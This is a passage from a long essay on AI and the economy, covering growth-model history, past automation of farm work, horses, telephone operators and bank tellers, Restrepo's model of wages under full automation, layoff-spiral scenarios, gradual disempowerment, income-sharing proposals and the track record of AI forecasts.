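where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is anything above 0, growth accelerates and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's estimate for B is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46).

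The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Roodman (2026) reports the same median in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

Roodman's model fits ancient history better than modern history. When he used only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The smooth version of his curve implies growth of about 9% in 2026, three times the actual rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

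Roodman thinks the model's prediction of infinite output shows that it leaves out something important, such as natural resources or the time inventions take to spread. When he added resources that growth could use up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. His more useful result is theoretical: under fairly standard assumptions, growth accelerates once an economy can invest in technology as well as machines, so constant growth needs a special explanation.

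### How much can the old data tell us?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, wrote the most thorough criticism of this work, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He accepts that growth sped up enormously around the Industrial Revolution but finds very little evidence that this continued an older trend. As far as he can tell, all of Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. Hanson also concedes, in *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

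A small error in one of these estimates can make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't. Kremer's figures have population growing 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At that pace, it would have grown about 450-fold in the previous 10,000 years. His figures show only 42-fold growth in that period, from 4 million people to 170 million, which looks like a clear acceleration. But suppose the population in the year 1 was really 255 million, or 1.5 times his estimate. Then it grew 64-fold in the earlier period, compared with the 30-fold growth implied by the later pace, so growth didn't accelerate.

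Garfinkel ran a regression on the population data up to 1700 and couldn't rule out steady growth. His estimate of the exponent, which plays the same role as B, ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range also includes a lot of acceleration, so the result seems to show a lack of evidence for acceleration rather than evidence against it. Christiano replied that growth has still obviously accelerated since 1500, a period with better data.

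Another problem is that there have been so few transitions. Farming began separately in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution began once and then spread. If it had causes specific to its time and place, it may be weak evidence of what happens when an economy gets large enough. Garfinkel summarizes one such account, by the economic historian Robert Allen. Trade had made English wages unusually high, and England had unusually cheap coal, so it was profitable to invent machines that replaced workers with fuel. This wouldn't have been worthwhile where labour was cheap. High employment in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and count.

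In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. But he points out that believing in episodes doesn't imply that another is unlikely, since Hanson's account is based on episodes and still predicts very large changes within a century. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky also raises the possibility of a faster growth mode.

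The long record is therefore a good reason not to assume that growth will stay near 3% forever, but it is a poor guide to when growth might change. Two or three transitions are too few to predict a date, and the curves that do predict one have been wrong about the last fifty years. The case for explosive growth depends much more on whether AI can replace labour, and the history of automation is more useful for judging that.

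### Five earlier cases

The table compares five American examples of machines taking over work.

| Case | What the machines took over | How long it took | Was there new work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm workers | One task after another | About 200 years | Yes, in factories, offices and services |
| Horses and mules | Almost everything they did | About 40 years on farms, less in cities | Very little |
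| Telephone operators | Connecting calls, which was most of the job | One night in a single exchange, about 60 years nationally | Yes, though many existing operators lost out |
| Bank tellers | Handling cash, then most reasons to visit a branch | More than 50 years, and still going | Yes, for a time |
| Factory steam engines | The source of power, not the workers | About 40 years to a large productivity gain | Mostly the same workers, in redesigned factories |

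About three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, around 40% in 1900 and 2% in 2000. No single invention caused this decline. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving the work of at least 1.7 million people a year. That equals 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910, which was about 6.3 million by their figures. Other machines, better crops and better-paid jobs elsewhere account for much of the rest.

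Farm workers could find other jobs because there is a limit to how much people eat. When food got cheaper, people spent the money they saved on other things, and workers were needed to make them. The shift was also slow enough for much of it to happen between generations, as farmers' children took jobs in town. During the twentieth century, farming's share of employment fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year. If AI took over half of all work in ten years, the shift would be about 13 times as fast.

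### What happened to the horses

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode, and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). The number of tractors rose from 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to farm census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

The number of horses fell slowly at first and then faster, by about 3% a year from 1920 to 1940, 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year from 1950 to 1958. Early tractors could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could do both. Falling prices for horses and feed probably helped keep horses competitive for longer, and farmers had little reason to replace healthy animals they already owned.

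The number of horses also fell more slowly than the amount of work they did. Csorba reports that in 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses used them on fewer than ten days a year. Cities changed faster, and the number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925 as cars and lorries took over transport.

A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, whether or not it worked. Once its work was worth less than its upkeep, a farmer had good reason to get rid of it. By 1956, about half of the horses and mules leaving farms were becoming animal food. In 1999 the United States again had about 5.3 million horses and similar animals, presumably kept mostly for riding and sport, for which a machine is no substitute.

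### Operators and tellers

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by hand, and the job was one of the most common for young American women. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024), studies what happened when AT&T installed mechanical switches. AT&T automated over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940, but didn't convert its last manual exchange until 1978. Because cities automated at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had just automated with those that hadn't.

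The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50–80% after a city automated its exchanges. Young women who entered the job market afterwards were still no less likely to find work, because jobs for secretaries, typists and restaurant staff grew. But ten years later, women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

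With AI, employers so far are mostly keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer young people, so this time newcomers may have the most trouble. Operators were also only a few per cent of working young women, so other employers could take them on fairly easily. That would be much harder if AI automated many office jobs at once, including the secretarial jobs that absorbed would-be operators.

Bank tellers are a favourite example of automation that didn't destroy jobs. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban bank branch employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, as cash machines took over part of their work. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in cities. The two changes nearly cancelled out:

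(13 ÷ 20) × 1.43 ≈ 0.93.

Each branch had 35% fewer tellers, but the total number of tellers in urban branches fell by only about 7%. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling and advising.

People who tell this story often leave out what happened after about 2010, when customers began to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. The number of US tellers fell from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 in 2023. Cash machines did one of a teller's tasks and made the others cheaper to offer, while banking apps removed the need to visit a branch. AI could likewise make an occupation more productive at first and unnecessary later, so stable employment in the first years wouldn't be much reassurance.

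### The wait for electricity

A technology that eventually transforms production can take decades to raise output. The economic historian Paul David made this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were wondering why computers hadn't made firms more productive. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

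In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners at first only replaced the engine with one large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work required, in lighter, single-story buildings. Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to do this, so many waited until the old one wore out.

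Most executives still see no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. If AI is like electricity, that is roughly what the early years should look like, so it is only weak evidence against large gains later, though it is evidence against large gains soon. AI could spread faster than electric motors did because firms already own computers that can access it and agents could help redesign the work. Firms would still have to decide who is responsible for what, and some would have to abandon systems they had just paid for.

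### Horses or farm workers?

Whether people end up more like the farm workers or the horses depends mainly on what work is left for them to do. Farm workers could move to other jobs because machines had automated farming tasks but not the abilities behind them. Someone who could repair a plough could learn to repair a car. Horses had little to offer except muscle, and once engines supplied that more cheaply, other industries had no use for them.

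AI would resemble the farm case if it took over particular occupations while people stayed better or cheaper at many others, and if the change was slow enough for workers to move into those. It would resemble the horse case if it could do nearly every task, including new ones soon after they appeared, for less than it costs a person to live. That would require robots as well as software agents. Even then, people, unlike horses, would own property and have votes.

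In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares machines' growing abilities to water rising over a landscape of human tasks. So far machines have taken over a few more tasks each year, and most people have moved to other work that became more valuable. But if many jobs are about equally hard to automate, a small improvement in machines could let them take over most of those jobs at once. He expected this to happen with copied human minds, which would be about as good as people at everything.

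Today's AI is much more uneven. It can prove famous theorems and still fail at ordinary office projects, so it is more likely to take over some tasks well before others. That favours the farm case for now, but perhaps not for long. Replacing horses took decades partly because factories had to build nearly five million tractors, and each improvement reached a farm only when the farmer bought a new tractor. An improved AI model can reach every firm that uses it the day it is released. A woman who became a typist instead of a telephone operator in 1930 could get decades of work before word processors arrived. If AI can learn a displaced worker's next job about as quickly as she can, moving to that job would gain her very little time.

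## What would people earn and control if AI could do all work?

Moving to a new job wouldn't help workers if AI could do every job. People might still find work, however, because running AI also costs money. In Restrepo's model of an economy where AI can do everything and compute keeps growing, wages stay above zero, but nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

### Why AI would take over the essential work

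Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy needs ever more bottleneck work to keep growing, such as producing food and energy or doing research. If the amount of this work stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work. The July 2025 draft of *We Wont be Missed* calls this accessory work and suggests that it might include fine dining, religious work, judging court cases and academic economics.

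He proves that AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. Under this principle, two countries can both gain from trade if each concentrates on what it is relatively best at, even if one is better at everything. By the same reasoning, AI should leave people the work they are relatively best at.

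A small example shows why it wouldn't. Suppose an economy of 100 people needs equal amounts of planning and care. Each person can produce one unit of either. AI needs one unit of compute for a unit of planning but four for a unit of care, so people are relatively better at care. Each unit of output in the table combines one unit of planning and one of care.

| Situation | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
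|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1,100 units of compute, AI can only plan | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,100 units of compute, AI can do both | 300 | 80 | 27% |
| 11,000 units of compute, AI can do both | 2,280 | 80 | 3.5% |

In the second row, AI could produce 1,100 units of planning, but 1,000 of them would be useless because people can provide only 100 units of care. Once AI can do both, moving 800 units of compute into care adds 200 units of care and triples output, even though AI is relatively bad at care. All the people still work in care, as Ricardo's principle predicts, but the principle doesn't require AI to specialize too. Similarly, a large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods.

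The example also shows how AI would set wages. When AI does both tasks, a pair takes five units of compute, so each unit is worth a fifth of a pair. A carer saves four units and so earns four-fifths of a pair. No employer would pay more, because AI would be cheaper, and competition for workers keeps employers from paying less. Restrepo's general result is that workers who compete with AI earn the value of the compute that would replace them. Ten times as much compute would make the economy much richer without changing wages.

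Better software wouldn't necessarily lower wages either. If every task took half as much compute, each carer would save half as much compute, but each unit of it would be worth twice as much. Carers' wages would fall only if software improved faster at care than at planning.

Some accessory work may still be done only by people, but it wouldn't make them rich. If they earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, someone would automate the work. Restrepo explains that no one automates this work because so many people already do it that its price is too low to justify using compute.

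### How small could labour's share get?

Restrepo also derives an upper limit on the share of income that goes to workers:

labour share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total compute and H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work. His highest estimate for a human brain is 10^18 operations a second, so for 8 billion people

H = 8 × 10^9 × 10^18 = 8 × 10^27.

He cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 for Q, which would limit labour's share to 8 × 10^−27. His figure for today's compute is 10^21. At that level, people would make up more than 99.9999% of the total, so the formula puts almost no limit on labour's share at present.

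The 10^54 figure is speculation about the distant future, and computers on that scale would need resources far beyond the Earth's. It is more useful to estimate when Q will overtake H, because labour's share could be at most half after that. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents comes to about 1.5 × 10^22 operations a second, already 15 times Restrepo's figure. The table assumes that this total grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales.

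| Operations a second to replace one person | H | When compute would overtake H |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | Late 2027 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | Late 2032 |
| 10^18 | 8 × 10^27 | About 2040 |

These dates apply only if AI can do all work by then, including physical work. The first row should be judged by how much compute an AI needs to do a person's job. It may look far too low, but GPT-5 needs even less compute to produce text at the speed of human thought.

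### Would workers be poorer?

Workers can still earn a good income if wages are a tiny share of an enormous economy. In the planning and care example, workers earn 80 in total with AI and 50 without it. Restrepo proves that, if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages can't fall below what they would be without AI.

In his proof, some workers move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before AI. If they produced more there than they earned outside, moving them would raise the economy's total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so no such gain can exist. The workers must therefore earn at least as much outside as they would in the zone.

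This guarantee doesn't protect everyone's income. A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that wages and income from land together still couldn't fall. But wages alone could fall, which would hurt people who own no land. The guarantee also covers only the total, so one profession could lose most of its income while another gained.

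The proof's biggest weakness is that it compares full automation with no automation, while today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work. In the example, total wages double once AI can plan, then fall by a fifth once it can also care for people. In *Discussion*, their reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection and call the benefits to workers "much less assured". They cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

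Wages also depend on what limits automation on the way to full automation. In Restrepo's model, if the limit is a shortage of compute, total wages rise gradually as compute grows. If the limit is what AI knows how to do, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of everyone with a particular skill. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with compute limiting some tasks and ability limiting others.

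### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and examine what happens as machines take over harder and harder tasks. In their model, automation pushes people out of tasks, but investment in machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

A simple version of their model has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, one unit of labour and K units of capital, which is as productive as labour at automated tasks. If machines can do a fraction φ of tasks and labour is still scarce,

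Y = 1 ÷ [φ²/K + (1 − φ)²] and wage = Y² × (1 − φ)².

When φ reaches K ÷ (K + 1), there are no longer enough human-only tasks to keep everyone busy. Some people have to do work that machines can also do, and the wage drops to 1, which is what a unit of capital earns.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 units of capital | Wage with 9 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
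| 75% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With 3 units of capital, wages have collapsed by the time machines can do three-quarters of tasks, whereas wages at that point are four times as high with 9 units and collapse later. Wages can therefore fall long before AI can do everything, and more investment can reverse the fall as long as enough tasks still need humans. At full automation, more capital no longer raises wages. The final wage is no lower than it would be with no automation, in line with Restrepo's guarantee, but a worker who was earning 4 would have lost three-quarters of her pay.

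Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with different assumptions about how hard the remaining tasks are.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of tasks each period, never all of them | Rise indefinitely, about as fast as over the past century |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse much sooner |
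| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, then a long series of harder ones | Collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

In the two AGI scenarios, growth is roughly ten times that of business as usual, yet wages collapse. The five- and twenty-year dates come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and the model doesn't test whether they are realistic. A later summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), emphasizes that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives.

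Governments could slow this process. If they reserved enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, labour could stay scarce and wages could keep rising. Korinek and Suh also find that slower automation could greatly benefit workers, but that the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output.

### Could mass layoffs crash the economy?

These models assume that someone buys everything the economy produces. CitriniResearch's widely read essay *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 2026) describes what might happen if nobody did. The investor Alap Shah supplied the idea. CitriniResearch presents the essay as a memo from June 2028 and describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

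In the story, coding agents become good enough for companies to build software they used to rent. Software firms lose customers, dismiss staff and spend some of the savings on AI. Firms in other industries do the same. Dismissed office workers take worse jobs. One product manager's income falls from $180,000 to $45,000 when she becomes an Uber driver. Because these workers spend less, firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and replace more of their own staff to protect their profits. AI keeps improving, and the cycle repeats.

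The damage then spreads to finance. Software companies default on loans that life insurers hold, and people with excellent credit records struggle to pay their mortgages. Tax receipts fall just as more people need help. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, the US stock market is 38% below its peak, and labour's share of national income has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years.

In the essay's example, a typical firm cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending in the economy falls only if the people who receive this money spend less of it than the workers did.

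People would probably spend less in total at first, because income would move from workers to owners of capital, who are richer and save more. If workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 40%, moving 10% of national income from workers to owners reduces consumption by 5% of national income (10% × (0.9 − 0.4)). Investment, exports or government spending would have to fill that gap, or lower prices would have to encourage people to spend more.

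Most of the economists' replies are about whether anything would prevent the recession the essay describes. The trading firm Citadel Securities answered the essay within days. In its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), strategist Frank Flight points out that output and spending are equal by definition in national accounts, so if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. This is a good objection to the essay's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the economy. But it doesn't rule out the recession, because output in the essay's story starts to fall in 2027.

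Flight also argues that profits don't vanish, since owners reinvest, distribute or spend them and governments tax them. And if firms tried to replace office workers all at once, the demand for chips would push up the price of compute until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks. This limit on replacing workers would weaken as factories made more chips.

Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that there isn't, because AI would create so many attractive new products that people would want to spend. This may be true of people with money, but a worker who has lost her income can't buy the new products even if she wants them.

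Speed is the weakest part of the scenario. In the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* (2026), the economist Anil Kashyap objects that large organizations couldn't respond nearly as fast as the essay assumes. US unemployment was about 4.3% when the essay appeared and 4.0% in November 2026, when the scenario already has waves of layoffs. A slower transition would give new jobs more time to appear. In the model of *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), labour's share of income doesn't fall if new human tasks absorb workers faster than AI displaces them.

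A government could also respond by sending people money, as many did in 2020. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* argues that AI probably won't crash the economy, and that policymakers would know how to deal with a crash if it did. This is convincing for a sudden fall in spending, but less so for a permanent fall in wages, which would require permanent payments.

Workers could also do badly for decades without any crash. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain during the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. This precedent supports the essay's warning about who gets the gains, but not the collapse it describes.

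### Why firms might automate too much

The essay calls each firm's decision rational and the combined result catastrophic. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turn this idea into a model. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and AI can do it for $30. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost wages elsewhere. Automating the task saves the firm $70 but reduces the whole industry's sales by

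0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35.

If the industry has ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates almost twice as many tasks as would be best for all of them together (66.5 ÷ 35 = 1.9). This hurts owners as well as workers, and no firm can avoid the harm by automating less, because its rivals would go on automating. A monopoly would not automate too much in this way, because it would bear the whole loss.

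Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task, $31.50 in the example, can correct this. A universal income would support people's living standards but wouldn't change what a firm gains from automating one more task. Giving workers shares in their firms helps only partly. In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products, which exaggerates the lost sales. If they spend some of their profits there, the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear. The model describes too much automation, a much milder problem than an endless spiral.

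### Would people still be in charge?

In the last row of the planning and care table, a strike by every worker would cut output by only 3.5%, whereas without AI it would stop the economy. Workers would therefore lose bargaining power, and some researchers worry that people would lose political power too.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the most general version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People influence governments and companies openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these institutions can't function without them. Companies need staff, governments need taxpayers and officials, and rulers need soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI did all this work, leaders would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content.

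This could happen without any AI rebelling. Each replacement could look sensible, because a company or country that kept relying on slower, more expensive human decisions would fall behind its rivals. Losing influence in one area could also make people lose it in others. Companies that earned most of the income could pay for lobbying and shape what people read, which could lead to laws that favour more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose their influence permanently, without any single moment when they chose to give it up.

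Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI to oil. Governments that get most of their money from oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, and some have neglected schools and suppressed opposition. Drago and Laine expect AI to create similar incentives, since a government could collect its revenue from a few companies that employ almost nobody. This change would strongly affect the US government, because most of its revenue comes from taxes on people's pay.

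Norway is the best counterexample among oil-rich countries. It was a stable democracy before it discovered large reserves, and it has remained one while saving much of the money in a public fund. This suggests that good institutions can survive new wealth if they exist before it arrives. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work and pay taxes on what they earn, so Norway's case doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its people's labour.

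Retired people do little paid work, yet governments pay them pensions and politicians compete for their votes, which is another reason to doubt that people without work would lose their income and political influence. But current workers fund those pensions, and support them partly because they expect to retire too. If hardly anyone worked, people would have to rely on votes and law alone to secure an income.

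A majority can vote to tax AI companies, courts can enforce property rights, and anyone who owns shares or land has an income that doesn't depend on a job. These protections are considerable, but they work only if officials obey the law and elections stay fair, and concentrated wealth can undermine both. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Workers might then earn even less than the wages guaranteed in Restrepo's model, which assumes competitive markets.

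The incentives are therefore a real danger, but they don't necessarily mean that people would lose control. Much depends on whether people secure a claim to the income from AI while employers and governments still need them.

### Proposals for sharing the income

Restrepo suggests that a government could either tax the owners of compute and pay a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute what it earns. The CitriniResearch scenario includes fictional versions of both. One proposed law would tax the compute used to run AI and send the money to displaced workers. Another would give the public a permanent claim on the returns from AI infrastructure and pay households a dividend.

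The cost of replacing lost wages depends mainly on how much the economy grows. Suppose wages are 60% of national income and fall to nothing. Replacing them would take 60% of national income if the economy stayed the same size, but only 20% if it tripled. The economy would triple in 20 years at the average growth rate in RAND's Agent World. If AI mostly displaced workers without adding much output, the payments would be far harder to afford.

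A universal income is simple to pay, but later governments could cut it, and recipients who no longer worked could not threaten to strike in response. Giving people shares in AI companies might be more secure, because taking away property is usually harder than reducing a benefit. But many people would sell their shares if they needed the money, and a few buyers could end up owning most of them. A public fund that couldn't sell its shares would avoid this, though whoever controlled the fund would have great power over AI companies.

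National schemes also leave out most of the world. The CitriniResearch essay describes Indian software firms, which export more than $200 billion of services a year, losing their contracts to AI agents. If American companies owned those agents, a dividend for American households would not help programmers in India. India could tax the use of foreign AI, but it would have much less to tax than the country where the profits arise.

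## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

How soon governments might need such schemes depends on when AI can do most work. The last century's best-known predictions that machines would replace human work were much too early. More recently, forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests.

### Three famous predictions

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He was about right, since output per person in the United States has risen roughly sixfold. He also thought people would need to work only about 15 hours a week by then, but employees of private American firms still average about 34. Keynes expected people to choose leisure once they had met their basic needs, but most used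 their higher productivity to buy more things.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, computers could run spreadsheets but couldn't hold a conversation. Simon had made a similar mistake in 1958, when he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 39 years later. Simon was more cautious about employment, because he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers in person.

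In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations. The 47% was an estimate of what computers would be technically able to do, though many people read it as a forecast of job losses. The United States now has over 20 million more jobs than in 2013.

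Frey and Osborne's forecast runs until 2033, but its ranking of occupations already looks poor. Their model gave accountants and waiters a 94% chance of automation, software developers about 4% and mathematicians about 5%, but AI is now strongest at programming and mathematics. The estimated share of jobs at high risk also depended heavily on the method. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz and colleagues accounted for differences in tasks between people with the same job title, and put only 9% of jobs at high risk.

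### Forecasts that AI overtook

In a 2021 contest organized by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters predicted that the best AI would score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022 and 52% by mid-2025. The best AI scored 50% in mid-2022, close to what they had predicted for three years later.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

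Even forecasts for the same year can underestimate AI progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task, on METR's scale, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) were between 3 and 4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of AI handling 8-hour tasks by 2030, but Naam's estimates for the newest models already imply about 6 to 9 hours.

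These examples exaggerate how often AI beats expectations, because wrong forecasts are more memorable. AI 2027, for instance, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. When forecasters have been wrong, they have tended to underestimate AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and to overestimate how soon machines would change the amount of work people do.

### When might AI match people?

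The institute's panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

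The assumption matters. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives these rough overall chances:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The panel was forecasting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers objected to how it had presented one of them, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

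Wording had an even larger effect in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023. The median date by which machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment. However, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the difference in wording probably explains most of the 69-year gap.

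The previous year's survey had put both dates much later, at 2060 and 2164. A survey's median can also change because different people answer. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by following individual forecasters. In 2025, most of them, including the AI 2027 team, moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier.

### What do economists expect?

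*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of forecasts about AI's economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast what they actually expected to happen to the US economy, then what would happen if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

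The table gives the median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the yearly average over the preceding five years. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% |
| AI experts | 3% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
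| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

Even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is less than a fifth of the 30% that counts as explosive growth. The median economist saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the rapid scenario, whereas some growth modellers put the chance of explosive growth this century at about half if AI can do nearly all work. The survey's scenario differs slightly because people remain better than AI at some tasks, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

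Economists mainly cited slow adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt the technology.

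Economists expected 59.2% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 55% if it is rapid. Among 270 million adults, that difference is about 11 million people. This would be a large loss, but more than half of adults would still be in the labour force two decades after AI had surpassed people at most tasks. The economists were also very unsure, with an 80% range that went down to 45.5%.

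Their forecasts for particular jobs are harder to reconcile with what AI can do now. In the rapid scenario, they expected skilled trade and industrial jobs to fall from 13% to 8% of the labour force by 2050, and office jobs to stay at about 20%. Their rankings of occupations by expected job growth to 2030 were unrelated to a standard rating of how exposed each occupation is to language models.

### Why do the answers differ so much?

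Karger and colleagues find that economists' long-run forecasts differ more because economists disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy than because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Two economists who agreed completely about the AI of 2030 could still disagree about growth in 2050. Disagreement within each group of forecasters was also larger than the differences between groups.

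Surveys of AI companies' staff show a wider gap. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reported that 91% of the company's employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The 91% figure is compatible with the expert panel's median of 2050, because AI could make one such discovery while still being unable to do most office jobs.

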